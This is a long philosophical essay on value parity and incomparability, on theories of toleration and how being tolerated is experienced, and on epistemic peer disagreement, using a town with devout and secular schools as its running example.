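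A difference with a size but no direction is a puzzling idea. Chang once compared it to the distance between London and Glasgow, which is 345 air miles whichever way you fly. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, replies that the analogy fails because a city cannot have more or less distance the way a thing can have more or less value. If we ask which city is further north, the difference has a direction. He proposes to define parity using only "better". Roughly, two things are on a par if neither is better than the other and some third thing is either better than one and almost but not quite better than the other, or worse than one and almost but not quite worse than the other.

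### The chaining argument

Both Raz and Chang can accept the small-improvement argument, so Chang needs another argument to show that things on a par are comparable. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, assuming that neither is more creative and that they are not equally creative. Mozart is obviously more creative than Talentlessi, a terrible sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang then imagines improving Talentlessi slightly in one respect, then slightly in another, until he is as good as Michelangelo. Her premise is that one small change in a single respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. It follows that Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the chain, including Michelangelo. Since none of the three ordinary relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, they must be comparable in a fourth way.

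Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, points out that Chang's argument looks like a sorites, an ancient type of paradox that exploits vague words. Someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so it seems that someone with £1 million is not rich. Chang had anticipated this objection and argued that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative". Elson replies that the vagueness could be in the word "comparable" instead. Michelangelo might be clearly incomparable with Mozart and Talentlessi clearly comparable, with a blurred boundary somewhere between them. Chang's premise would then seem true at every step even though the conclusion was false. If the boundary is sharp, assuming the premise amounts to denying that the boundary exists, so Chang would have to refute her opponents before she could use it. Elson concludes that an argument of this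 kind cannot establish parity, but does not claim to have shown that there is none.

Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, identifies a point in the chain where comparability might fail. Suppose one career scores 5 for salary and 10 for its working environment, and another scores 1 and 5. The second is worse in both respects, so we can tell it is worse without weighing salary against environment. But suppose its salary rises one point at a time to 10. Once the salary passes 5, each career is better in one respect, and comparing them requires the kind of trade-off that believers in incomparability say is impossible. Chang had restricted her premise to pairs that already involve a trade-off. Boot answers that the chain would then have to start from a pair in which one side's advantage is too small to matter, or else assume that such trade-offs are possible.

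Both objections succeed against the chaining argument as a proof. They leave it open whether Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par or incomparable.

### Permissible rankings

The Swedish philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz does not defend the chaining argument. He wants to show that parity is at least a coherent idea, and he builds on a suggestion by the philosopher Joshua Gert that comparing the value of two things means saying which preferences between them are rational. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, considers all the rankings that a rational person who knew the options could have, and defines four relations:

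- x is *better* than y if every permissible ranking puts x above y.
- x and y are *equally good* if every permissible ranking ties them.
- x and y are *on a par* if some permissible rankings put x above y and others put y above x.
- x and y are *incomparable* if every permissible ranking leaves a gap between them, with neither a preference nor a tie.

Suppose we score lives on devotion and achievement. Life A scores 8 for devotion and 3 for achievement, and life B scores 4 and 7. Each permissible ranking gives devotion a weight of *w* and achievement a weight of 1 − *w*, where *w* can be any value from 0.3 to 0.7. A's total is then 3 + 5*w* and B's is 7 − 3*w*. A ranks higher if *w* is above 0.5 and B ranks higher if it is below, so the two lives are on a par.

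Now raise B's achievement slightly to get B+, which is (4, 7.4) and has a total of 7.4 − 3.4*w*.

| Weight on devotion | A (8, 3) | B (4, 7) | B+ (4, 7.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 6.38 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.36 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 5.02 |

B+ ranks above B at every permissible weight, so it is better than B. But it ranks below A when the weight on devotion is above about 0.52, so it is not better than A. So all the premises of the small-improvement argument are true here, even though nobody is ignorant of anything.

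Many lives in this example are simply better or worse than others. A life at (6, 1) has more devotion than B but is worse at every permissible weight. Even at 0.7, the weight that suits it best, it scores 4.5 to B's 4.9. A life at (6, 8) is less devout than A but better, scoring 6.6 to A's 6.5 at the same weight. So someone who thinks that A and B are on a par can consistently criticise other lives of either kind.

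Rabinowicz needs only the rankings, and the scores are just a convenient way to produce them, so his account doesn't require the common unit that incommensurable values lack. The range of permissible weights, 0.3 to 0.7, is harder to justify. If the devout insist that any reasonable person gives devotion a weight above 0.5, then on their view A is better than B. The model illustrates what it would mean for two lives to be on a par, but it doesn't establish that any two lives are on a par.

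Philosophers who favour vagueness can use the same table. They would treat each weight as one acceptable way to make the word "better" precise, and conclude that "A is better than B" is indeterminate, whereas Rabinowicz concludes that it is false. Chang rejects Rabinowicz's analysis for a different reason. She thinks that how two things compare is a separate question from how a person should respond to them. If "better" just meant "what one must prefer", people who think it is sometimes fine to settle for less than the best would be contradicting themselves, and she doubts that a definition can refute them. Rabinowicz granted in *Value relations revisited* (2012) that his model was open to several objections, which he tried to meet by reinterpreting preference.

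### Why a range of scores is not enough

If each option is given a single number, no two options can be on a par, because two numbers are either equal or one is greater. This is true of economists' measures of utility and of the reward models that developers use to train AI systems. A natural remedy is to give each option a range. In the table, A's scores run from 4.5 to 6.5 and B's from 4.9 to 6.1. Gert proposed that one thing is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. But B+ runs from 5.02 to 6.38, which overlaps with B's range, so Gert's rule wrongly implies that B+ is not better than B.

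In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang (2005) shows that under some plausible assumptions, only one rule for comparing ranges of value leaves room for parity. Under this rule, two things with identical ranges are equally good. If the ranges differ, one thing is better when neither end of its range is lower than the corresponding end of the other's. Two things are on a par only if one range extends beyond the other at both ends.

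The rule gives the right answers for A, B and B+, but it can go wrong with these totals. If B's achievement rises to 8, its range becomes 5.2 to 6.8. Both ends are now higher than A's, so B counts as better under the rule. But at a weight of 0.7, A still scores higher, 6.5 to 5.2. The rule misses this because it compares the ends of the ranges, which can come from different weights.

We could fix this example by choosing the ends of the ranges differently. With two criteria, a life that wins at both extreme weights wins at every weight between them, so two numbers for each life can be enough. Chang's counterexample has three options that differ in three ways. Suppose apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par in tastiness. It seems possible that a mixture of any two is better than either of its ingredients, but not better than the third juice, which tastes quite different.

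No set of ranges can represent this under Chang's rule. Since the three juices are on a par, their ranges must fit inside one another. Suppose apple has the widest range, orange the next widest, and pineapple the narrowest. Anything better than both apple and pineapple must have a top at least as high as apple's and a bottom at least as high as pineapple's. That makes it better than orange too, so the apple and pineapple mixture cannot be better than only its own ingredients. The same problem arises for one of the mixtures whichever juice has the widest range. Chang concludes that no reasonable model based on ranges can capture parity. Rabinowicz's approach can represent the juices with three permissible rankings, each of which puts a different plain juice above the mixture of the other two.

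### Choosing between options on a par

A rational person may choose either of two options on a par, but Chang does not think this is like tossing a coin between equals. In *Hard Choices* she argues that people can *commit* to one option by putting their will behind something about it, such as the financial security of a legal career. This gives them a new reason to choose it. They can also *drift* into an option, as she says many law students do, because it is the easiest or will please their parents. Drifting is rational too, though it does less to make them who they are.

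This freedom has a limit when one choice follows another. Someone living B+ could switch to A, since neither is better, and later switch from A to B for the same reason. She would end up with a worse version of the life she started with. Chang concludes that what a person may choose between options on a par depends on what she has already chosen. If she gave up B+ for A, she may not then give up A for B. But Broome thinks the person may change her mind if she disowns her earlier choice. He finds her position puzzling only if she endorses both choices at once.

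Boot argues that parity is no more help with these choices than incomparability as Raz understands it. For Raz, reason can rule out bad options, but the will has to choose among those that remain. Whether two options are on a par or incomparable, reason permits both and requires neither, and a person has to avoid the same losing sequence of choices. Chang criticised Raz for relying on the will, but later relied on it herself. She would reply that parity is a conclusion about how the options compare, whereas incomparability is the lack of one, so a choice between incomparable options falls outside reason. But if there are good reasons for choosing either option, it is hard to see why their being incomparable should make the choice less rational. Boot seems right about what a person may do. The difference between parity and incomparability matters more to how that person can regard the life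 they turned down, and perhaps to how communities can regard each other.

### Better in what respect?

According to Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on the subject, one thing can be better than another only in some respect, just as it can be greater only in some respect. One stick can be greater than another in length or in mass, and oranges are better than apples for preventing scurvy. Chang calls this respect the *covering value*. It can include several other values, as "goodness as a career" includes salary and interesting work.

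Some puzzles disappear once we name the covering value. Rabinowicz discusses a hotel manager who gives a poor family an ordinary room instead of the presidential suite. The suite is better as luxury accommodation, so the manager may seem to have chosen the worse room on purpose. But the family came for shelter, and the ordinary room may provide that just as well.

It is less clear what the covering value should be for moral codes. Chang's example is the samurai code of honour and the Protestant work ethic. We could compare how well each would reduce a trade deficit, but that would not compare their intrinsic merits. If no covering value includes those merits, the codes are neither comparable nor incomparable in that respect, because both claims require a covering value. "Goodness as a moral code" might be a suitable one. If so, anyone who calls the codes incomparable has to show that they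 cannot be compared by that standard.

The town has a similar problem with its schools. It can compare them by reading scores or by how much scripture the children know, but the quarrel is about which school gives a better upbringing. The majority think a child's readiness to question the law makes an upbringing better, while the devout think it makes it worse. The model of permissible weights does not fit this disagreement, because on that model more of each good always counts in a life's favour. It better fits the choice facing a young woman in the devout community who sees good in both lives. Chang says philosophers who debate whether values can be compared are mainly concerned with choices of this kind, made within a single way of life. To say that two whole ways of life are on a par, we would first need a covering value that does not already favour one of them.

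## How toleration works and how it differs from pluralism

The town's two groups can leave each other's schools alone without agreeing on how their ways of life compare, even if each thinks the other's school is bad. This is *toleration*, the choice not to interfere with something one judges wrong, for reasons that outweigh the objection. The German political philosopher Rainer Forst observes in *Toleration in Conflict* that toleration limits the damage a dispute does without resolving it.

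### Objection, acceptance and rejection

Forst divides toleration into three components, adapting an analysis by the political theorist Preston King. He sets them out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*:

- *Objection*: the tolerant person judges a belief or practice to be wrong or bad.
- *Acceptance*: the person also has reasons to put up with it, which outweigh the objection without cancelling it.
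- *Rejection*: beyond some point there are stronger reasons not to put up with it, and these set the limits of toleration.

In *Between Domination and Justice*, a short essay for general readers, Forst points out that we say we tolerate a friend's opinion or the smell of a food only if something about it bothers us. In the town, the majority object to the scripture school because they think it leaves children unable to judge for themselves. They may still accept it because closing it would embitter their neighbours, or because they think parents are entitled to a say. But they would reject it if the teachers beat children for asking questions.

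The components set two boundaries, one between what a person approves of and what they find wrong but tolerable, and another between the tolerable and the intolerable. Public arguments about the limits of toleration concern the second boundary, but the first can also move when people change their minds about what is wrong. If the majority came to think the scripture school was as good as their own, they would approve of it instead of tolerating it.

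Toleration also has to be voluntary. Someone who would stop a practice if they could is only enduring it. But a person can tolerate a practice without having the power to stop it, as long as they would not use that power if they had it. The devout, who are outnumbered, can therefore tolerate the secular schools, though their neighbours may have trouble telling whether they do.

*Toleration and Political Conflict* (Heysse, 2010) starts from Bernard Williams's remark that toleration seems to be "at once necessary and impossible". Europeans learned from their religious wars that they needed it. It looks like an impossible virtue because a tolerant person must have good reasons to want a practice to stop and good reasons not to stop it, and must still be ready to stop other things, such as crimes. This is complicated but not contradictory. For example, you can think that a friend's marriage is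 a mistake and have excellent reasons not to interfere.

### Three paradoxes

Forst finds a paradox in each component. The paradox of the *tolerant racist* concerns objection. Suppose a racist chooses not to discriminate against people he despises because doing so would hurt his business. He objects to them but has a reason that outweighs the objection, so he seems tolerant. The more he despises them, the more tolerant he seems. Forst (2014), in *Toleration and Democracy*, replies that an objection must meet a minimal standard of reasonableness before restraint can count as a virtue. Other people need not share the objection, but it cannot rest on hatred or irrational prejudice. Asking a racist to be tolerant treats his racism as one more view about how to live, when he ought to give it up.

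This seems right about virtue, though the racist's neighbours are still better off if he restrains himself. The standard is also harder to apply in cases such as same-sex marriage, where many opponents regard their objection as a religious conviction and their critics regard it as a prejudice.

The paradox of *moral toleration* is that it can be morally right to allow what is morally wrong, if the objection to a practice and the reasons for accepting it are both moral. Forst's solution depends on a distinction between ethics and morality. In his usage, *ethical* judgments are about what makes a life good, and a person can hold one without expecting everyone to accept it. *Moral* norms are about what people owe one another, and they need reasons that nobody could reasonably reject. A secular parent may think a childhood spent on scripture is narrow, and also see that this judgment gives nobody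 the right to close a religious school.

The solution works only for people who agree that their objection is ethical. Someone who believes abortion kills a person thinks it violates a duty people owe one another. Telling them that this is merely their view of the good life assumes they are wrong. Forst accepts that people will fight over where the distinction lies, but he thinks mutual toleration is impossible without it.

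The paradox of *drawing the limits* arises from the old principle that nobody has to tolerate the intolerant. The people who apply this principle also decide who counts as intolerant, and they have often decided badly. John Locke, one of the most famous defenders of toleration, thought that it should not extend to Catholics or atheists. The American scholar Stanley Fish drew the more radical conclusion that if every limit is an arbitrary act of intolerance, toleration ends as soon as anyone sets a limit.

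Forst answers that this argument confuses two kinds of refusal. A church that wants to ban its rivals and a state that stops it both refuse to tolerate something, but only the church rejects toleration as a norm. In his view, the limit of toleration is not arbitrary if it falls where people violate the basic rights of others or deny that they owe others any justification.

That determines who is entitled to complain, but not what to do about groups that would not tolerate others. Forst, discussing the campaign to ban the far-right National Democratic Party of Germany, argues that a party devoted to abolishing basic rights or democratic procedures cannot complain of intolerance, because it does not recognise the norm it is appealing to. The state may still have practical reasons to leave such a party alone, and even if there is a good case for acting, a ban may not be the right means. Suppose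 some of the devout announce that they will close the secular schools if they ever win a majority. The town does not have to tolerate this plan, but it could respond by giving both kinds of school legal protection, without restricting the scripture school.

### Permission, coexistence, respect and esteem

People who praise toleration and people who resent it often have different arrangements in mind. Forst distinguishes four such arrangements, which can all exist in one society.

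Under the *permission* conception, an authority or a majority lets a minority live by its beliefs as long as the minority accepts its inferior position. The French crown did this for Protestants in the Edict of Nantes of 1598. The stronger side alone decides what is objectionable, why to allow it and when to stop. Goethe was thinking of this arrangement when he wrote, "To tolerate means to insult."

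Under the *coexistence* conception, groups of roughly equal power put up with each other because they prefer it to conflict, as in the Peace of Augsburg of 1555. Each group tolerates the other and depends on the other's toleration. Because the arrangement is based on self-interest, it has the instability that Rawls saw in all such terms.

Under the *respect* conception, citizens who disagree deeply about how to live still regard each other as political equals and want their shared laws to rest on norms they can all accept. They may disagree about what equality requires. One model, *formal equality*, keeps religious differences out of public institutions, as when the French authorities held that religious headscarves have no place in public schools. Another, *qualitative equality*, can justify exemptions because such a rule is much easier to follow in some ways of life than in others.

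The *esteem* conception is more demanding because it requires tolerant people to find real value in the other group's beliefs, while still thinking those beliefs partly wrong and less attractive than their own. It is also the narrowest conception, since it gives no reason to tolerate anything one cannot value.

Some disputes about toleration are over which conception of it to adopt. In 1995 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a law requiring crucifixes in public classrooms. Defenders of the crucifixes understood toleration as permission. They held that the Christian majority should not try to convert anyone, but that minorities had to put up with the majority's symbols. On the respect conception, a public school has to be fair to all its pupils, so the law should not require one religion's symbol in classrooms. Because the two sides understood toleration differently, each could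 sincerely accuse the other of intolerance.

Forst defends the respect conception, but Heysse doubts that it stays distinct from the permission conception in practice. Sincere people will disagree about which norms everyone can accept. When a decision cannot wait, the majority makes it, and so again decides what to tolerate and where to stop. Heysse is right that respect does not abolish the power of majorities, but under the respect conception the majority still owes the minority reasons it could share, which a king granting permission does not.

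Heysse also discusses Williams's worry that social pressure may erode a minority's beliefs even when the state leaves the minority alone. The devout could keep their school and still see their children drawn away from the faith by the majority's films and shops. But if toleration required the majority to keep its disapproval to itself, nobody could voice the objection that toleration presupposes.

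### Why tolerate what is wrong?

Forst calls toleration *normatively dependent*, meaning that the reasons for objecting, accepting or rejecting have to come from other values. Some philosophers disagree and think toleration is valuable in itself, but most of its classic defenders justified it on other grounds.

One traditional argument for toleration is that nobody can force another person to believe. Christian writers had long held that only faith from inner conviction pleases God. Locke drew on this tradition in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), where he argued that the state should protect people's worldly interests and leave the care of their souls to them.

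Augustine had answered the argument almost thirteen centuries earlier. He had once accepted it, but he changed his mind during the Catholic Church's struggle with the Donatists, a rival Christian movement in North Africa. He cited many people who had returned to the Church under pressure and now sincerely believed. He thought force could not make people believe the truth, but it could make them question their errors and listen to those who taught it. Whether this works is an empirical question, and the town's schools suggest that it sometimes might. A government that wanted to end a religion would not have to change any adult's beliefs if it could control what every child learned.

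Locke also held that people answer to God alone for their faith. On this view, coercion is wrong even when it succeeds. But the argument depends on a religious premise, so it offers little to an atheist.

Pierre Bayle knew Augustine's arguments and tried to defend toleration without relying on the claim that belief cannot be forced. His *Commentaire philosophique* (1686) attacks the use of a line from one of Jesus's parables, "compel them to come in", to justify persecution. Bayle held that every sincere person, including an atheist, can recognise a duty to treat others as they would demand to be treated. By that standard, if the devout may close a secular school because it teaches error, the majority may close the scripture school for the same reason. Each side will reply that its own beliefs are true, but because both can say this, the reply doesn't justify closing either school.

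Bayle's argument lets believers go on thinking their religion true, but requires them to admit that it rests on faith, not on knowledge that reason could demonstrate to everyone. Someone who claims to know God's will as surely as arithmetic has no reason to accept this symmetry between religions. Forst builds his own theory on Bayle's, adding that everyone bound by a law has a right to justification. He acknowledges that critics may question the distinction between faith and knowledge.

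John Stuart Mill extended toleration beyond religion in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may use its power over people only to prevent serious harm to others. He also thought that false opinions are useful, because people learn by confronting them, and that unconventional "experiments in living" let individuals develop in their own way.

These arguments protect an eccentric better than they protect the scripture school. The devout are not experimenting, and they don't want their children to. As Forst objects, there may be good lives in which personal autonomy plays little part, so a defence of toleration that rests on autonomy can become a reason to reform people who live by tradition. The harm principle does not settle the matter either, since each group in the town believes the other's school harms children. Bayle's argument works best here, because it doesn't require either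 group to admire how the other lives.

### Toleration without pluralism

The table contrasts toleration with two attitudes that people often confuse with it.

| Attitude | Judgment of the other way of life | Conduct towards it | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | None, or none that matters to the person | Leaves it alone, and needs no reason to | When it starts to affect something the person cares about |
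| Toleration | Wrong or bad | Leaves it alone, for reasons that outweigh the objection | When the reasons for rejecting it outweigh the reasons for accepting it |
| Pluralist acceptance | Good, though different from one's own | Leaves it alone, and may help it to survive | When it serves no real good, or violates the minimum of shared morality |

A pluralist who sees the devout life as a good one has no objection to that life as a whole, and so nothing to tolerate in that respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about Confucian and Hindu traditions. Religious difference is valued so highly in some of their arguments that "toleration" may be the wrong word, because the objection seems to be missing. Pluralists still have plenty of other things to tolerate. For example, a pluralist who admires the devout for their learning may think their school day is far too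 long but put up with it.

A monist can be fully tolerant. In Jean Bodin's *Colloquium of the Seven*, a late sixteenth-century dialogue, speakers of different faiths argue about religion and nobody wins. They agree to respect one another because they see that reason alone cannot settle their differences, and a monist can accept that too.

Pluralism does not guarantee toleration, because recognising that something is good does not settle what one may sacrifice it for. A ruler who followed Machiavelli might see real worth in Christian humility and still suppress it for the sake of the state.

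### What it is like to be tolerated

Mirabeau told the French National Assembly in 1789 that the word "toleration" sounded tyrannical, since whoever can grant religious freedom can also withhold it. The American political theorist Wendy Brown made a related charge in *Regulating Aversion* (2006), writing that tolerance involves "the marking of subjects of tolerance as inferior, deviant, or marginal" (quoted in Cvetkovska, Verkuyten and colleagues, *Being tolerated*, 2021). Critics add that toleration discourages tolerated people from demanding anything better. Maykel Verkuyten, a social psychologist at Utrecht University, and his colleagues have tested whether toleration has these effects on minorities.

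Cvetkovska and colleagues studied 1,054 members of ethnic minorities in the United States. In a survey of 330 of them, those who more often felt that others merely put up with their group's way of life also reported more negative well-being. The association was about as strong as the one for discrimination. The researchers then asked 315 others to describe a time when people had accepted them, tolerated them or discriminated against them, and to rate how they had felt. Positive emotion averaged 5.84 out of 7 for acceptance, 3.26 for toleration and 2.43 for discrimination. Self-esteem and sense of control did not differ between these three groups.

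Memories of toleration are hard to isolate. The researchers had to discard 80 answers from the toleration group, 26 of them because they described open discrimination. So in a further experiment they asked 409 people to imagine wearing a T-shirt with symbols of their ethnic group to work. The boss either complimented it, disapproved but allowed it out of respect for free expression, or told them not to wear it again. Toleration again fell between the other two responses for both positive and negative emotion. But being tolerated threatened people's sense of worth and belonging as much as the ban did.

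Adelman, Yogeeswaran and Verkuyten (2023), in *The unintended consequences of tolerance*, separated disapproval from bad treatment more clearly. They ran four experiments with 1,758 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Each participant took a bogus personality test, was told they were "people-oriented", and joined three fictional teammates who were all "task-oriented". The teammates said they welcomed people-oriented colleagues, would put up with them, or did not want to work with them. The team then played an online game of catch. Welcoming and tolerating teammates included the participant equally, while rejecting teammates stopped throwing them the ball after the first round.

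The researchers pooled the results as correlations, where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum. Tolerated participants had far better well-being than rejected ones (.66) and somewhat worse well-being than accepted ones (.20). They also expected worse treatment from the team in future than accepted participants did (.30). Tolerated and accepted participants had received the ball equally often, so the disapproval alone must explain the gap between them.

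Toleration was closer to acceptance in this game, but closer to discrimination in the memories that Cvetkovska and colleagues collected. A likely reason is that the fictional teammates were scrupulously fair, whereas people who merely put up with a minority in real life often let it show. In *Being tolerated and being discriminated against*, Bagci, Verkuyten and colleagues surveyed 862 people from three stigmatised groups in Turkey: Kurds, LGBTI people and people with disabilities. Here too, those who felt more tolerated reported more threat to their identity, which was in turn linked to lower well-being, even after the researchers allowed for discrimination. Surveys like this cannot show whether feeling tolerated lowers well-being or the reverse.

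The evidence that toleration keeps people quiet is weaker. In the first American experiment by Adelman and colleagues, about 65 per cent of rejected participants complained about their team when invited to, compared with 9 per cent of the tolerated and 2 per cent of the accepted. The difference between the tolerated and the accepted was not statistically significant, and the researchers inferred that toleration suppresses protest, since the tolerated had more to protest about. In another experiment, 9 of 104 tolerated people voted the study down on a fake public review site, compared with 8 of 110 accepted people and 27 of 104 rejected people. But in the Dutch sample, the tolerated complained more than the accepted.

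The American results also have a simpler explanation. The later questionnaires asked about uncooperative teammates and whether to exclude anyone from future studies, but the tolerating teammates had cooperated. A person may feel slighted by a stranger's opinion of their working style and still see nothing to report. The experiments also do not show how a real minority behaves after depending on a majority's permission for decades.

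How toleration feels also depends on what came before it. *Being tolerated as a minority group member* (2024) reports an experiment in which 440 people went through two such teams in a row. Those who were tolerated after being rejected felt much better, and about as good as people whose first team had accepted them. Those who were tolerated after being accepted felt slightly worse. Adelman and colleagues mention a historical parallel from the sixteenth-century Dutch revolt against Catholic Spain, when some Protestant soldiers wore medallions that read "Better under the Turks than the Pope". The Ottomans tolerated Christians without treating them as equals.

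Brown's charge is therefore partly right, because knowing that others disapprove of you hurts even when they treat you fairly. But nearly all of this research concerns a majority that puts up with a minority, which is Forst's permission conception, and nobody in these experiments was in a position to tolerate the other side in return. Cvetkovska and colleagues suggest that toleration based on respect may feel more like acceptance.

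The form that equality takes may also matter. In *‘Are they just putting up with me’?*, Mor, Gündemir and van der Toorn (2025) studied 907 LGBTQ+ people and found that they had a stronger sense of being merely tolerated where employers played down differences between groups than where employers recognised and valued them. This gives some support to qualitative over formal equality, at least in workplaces.

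Acceptance makes people happier than toleration does, but it is not always possible. A company can ask its staff to welcome a colleague's working style because hardly anyone considers a working style sinful. The devout, however, believe it is a sin to teach children to choose their own law. They could tolerate the secular school now, but they would have to change their minds about what is good before they could accept it.

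## What it takes for communities to regard each other as on a par

The devout can regard their secular neighbours as equals in standing or judgement even if they never come to think well of secular life. *Parity of worth* holds between two ways of life when neither is better than the other, either because they are equally good or because they are on a par in Chang's sense. *Parity of standing* holds between people who are equal citizens, whatever the worth of their ways of life. *Parity of judgement* holds when both sides reason equally well about how to live.

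A teacher at the scripture school might think her secular neighbours should have the same vote and the same right to sit on the school board as she has. She might also find them as intelligent and honest as anyone in her congregation, but believe that God gave the law and that a life without it is worse. She would then be granting her neighbours parity of standing and judgement while denying that their way of life has parity of worth. Other combinations are possible. A visitor might think the devout life is as good as his own but that the devout believe in it for poor reasons. An official might think it equally good and still want to keep the devout off the school board.

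### Whether one way of life is as good as another

To compare whole ways of life, people need a covering value, the respect in which they compare them. Raz suggests one in his 1992 talk *Multiculturalism*. He thinks liberals should respect a culture for what it does for its members' well-being. The options that give a life its meaning, such as being a doctor or a parent, consist of practices too dense to learn from explicit rules, so people need to grow up in a culture. The town's two groups might do equally well by this measure, since both give their children occupations, friendships and a place in the world.

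Raz admits that this approach refuses to take cultures "at their own estimation", since it justifies religious cultures in human terms rather than the theological terms they use themselves. The teacher doesn't keep the law for the sense of identity it gives people, so she could agree that the two ways of life are on a par by Raz's measure and still deny that his measure is the one that counts.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thought that a shared standard might emerge from study. In *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), he discusses critics of school and university curricula who argued that the traditional reading list, made up almost entirely of works by dead white men, gave women and students from excluded groups a demeaning picture of themselves. Taylor responded by proposing a *presumption of equal worth*, under which we approach any culture that has animated a whole society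 for a long time on the assumption that it will "have something important to say to all human beings". He reasoned that a culture in which many different people have found meaning over many generations almost certainly contains something admirable, even if it also contains much to reject. He thought only arrogance would lead someone to rule this out in advance.

The presumption is a hypothesis, and only study can confirm it. Study may also change the student's idea of what is valuable. Someone who judges an Indian raga by the standards of European keyboard music will miss the point of it. The listener has to learn to see the European standards as one possibility among others and develop a vocabulary for comparing the two traditions. Taylor calls this a "fusion of horizons", a term he borrows from the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. A favourable verdict would then rest on standards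 that the listener did not have at the start.

Some multiculturalists held that equal respect requires people to conclude, not just presume, that other cultures are of equal worth. Taylor argues that nobody can be obliged to reach this conclusion. If a judgement of worth is about something independent of our wishes, a moral principle cannot dictate its content, any more than it could dictate that the earth is flat. If the judgement only expresses our wishes, giving it means taking sides, which is condescending to the people who asked for respect. They could also no longer complain that earlier judgements of their culture were mistaken, because wishes cannot be mistaken. And anyone who made a hasty favourable judgement would rely on their old standards, and so would praise the other culture for resembling their own.

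This argument is convincing, but Taylor's presumption is weaker than its name suggests. A culture can have something important to teach everyone without being as good as every other. Taylor himself expected cultures to make different contributions, and so to be superior to one another in particular respects. The town's majority could study the scriptures for years, come to admire the devout for their learning, and still think that children in the devout community grow up with too little choice. Berlin said in his Turin address, printed in The New York Review of Books, that he could admire what the ancient Greeks valued without sharing it.

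Raz doubts that people committed to one way of life can keep up even this much admiration. People whose work requires quick decisions have to cultivate decisiveness, and will tend to despise those who deliberate slowly. "They almost have to," he says. They can see in the abstract that contemplation is valuable too, but the disdain returns when they go back to their own pursuits. Catriona McKinnon's *Toleration and the Character of Pluralism* (2003) quotes a stronger claim from Raz's earlier work, that meanness and vulgarity rightly provoke an intolerant response. He wrote that people should curb this response, but that anyone who lacks it is short of moral sensibility.

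McKinnon points out that this hostility does not follow from value pluralism. Two ways of life can be incompatible, and impossible to rank, without their followers disliking each other. If Raz's claim is about human nature, it is sweeping and would be hard to defend. Whether hostility arises also seems to depend on the case. A surgeon who despises hesitation in other surgeons need not despise it in a monk, because she does not think monks should operate. But each of the town's two groups wants every child to have its own virtue, and having either virtue involves condemning the other, so some disdain is hard to avoid.

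### Equal citizens

Equal standing does not depend on what people think of how others live. A town can count devout and secular votes equally even if the voters think badly of each other's choices. But equal rights may not be enough for equal standing.

In her 2002 book *Toleration as Recognition*, the Italian political philosopher Anna Elisabetta Galeotti argues that the most important disputes about toleration in democracies arise between groups of unequal standing, and that treating them as differences of individual belief misses this. People take the majority's customs as the neutral background of public life and see a minority's as an intrusion. A ban on headscarves in French state schools leaves a Muslim girl with the same formal rights as her classmates, but she may well conclude that she belongs there only if she looks like them. Galeotti therefore wants public institutions to accept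 such differences openly. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of the book quotes her view that official acceptance of a different way of behaving, on proper grounds, "signifies recognition of that difference".

The devout in the town already have the vote and their own school. Galeotti's view might also require the town to avoid holding elections on their holy days, or to invite their pupils to the mayor's school prize-giving. These measures would add little to their legal rights, but would show that the town is theirs too. Galeotti calls the value of such acts symbolic, though she expects them to lead to real changes in people's lives. Her reviewer thinks "symbolic" understates how dramatic those changes could be.

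By "toleration as recognition", Galeotti means that the state should accept a practice as a legitimate part of public life without judging its merits. The mayor can give a prize to a pupil from the scripture school and have no opinion about whether scripture is the best thing to study. The political theorist Peter Jones objected that the idea is incoherent because toleration involves disapproval and recognition involves approval. His objection would succeed if Galeotti wanted the state to praise what it recognises, but she doesn't. In *The range of toleration*, she defends this conception over the traditional one for the politically important cases in a democracy.

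Private citizens have opinions about each other's practices. Galeotti observes in *Glen Newey's critique of political toleration* that a standard definition of toleration leaves open whether the tolerant person disapproves only of a practice or also of the people who engage in it. The difference matters because someone can reject a practice and still respect the people. In the town, that respect will be hard to convey, because a mother who is told that nothing is wrong with her, only with how she is raising her children, is unlikely to feel respected.

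Raz extends the demand from citizens to their communities. A multicultural state, he writes, "belongs to none of them", and no community should think that the others are there only because it tolerates them. Schools would teach children the traditions of their own community and of their neighbours. The scripture school would then have to teach its pupils about secular life, and some of the devout would see this as encouraging pupils to leave the community. Equal standing in this sense therefore burdens them, even though they remain free to think their own way of life the best.

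### Whether the other side reasons as well

The teacher thinks her neighbours reason as well as she does but have reached the wrong conclusion. Philosophers disagree about whether she can reasonably go on thinking this. They call two people *epistemic peers* on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at weighing it.

David Christensen imagines two friends in a restaurant who work out each person's share of the bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and they have been equally reliable in the past. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident, because neither has any independent reason to think the other made the mistake. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a general version, the *equal weight view*, on which you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. According to his rule, quoted by Benjamin Sherman,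 when you learn of the disagreement, your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given yourself, before thinking the question through, of being right if the two of you disagreed.

Suppose two people judge which of two horses won a close race, and each independently gets 80 per cent of such races right. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, and the chance of the reverse is the same. So if they disagree, each should be 50 per cent confident in her own verdict. If the first judge instead gets 90 per cent right, the two chances are 0.18 and 0.08, and she can be about 69 per cent confident. Elga argues that rejecting the rule leads to an absurdity, because a judge who favoured her own verdicts could conclude after many disputed races, without checking any results, that her equally good friend had made most of the mistakes.

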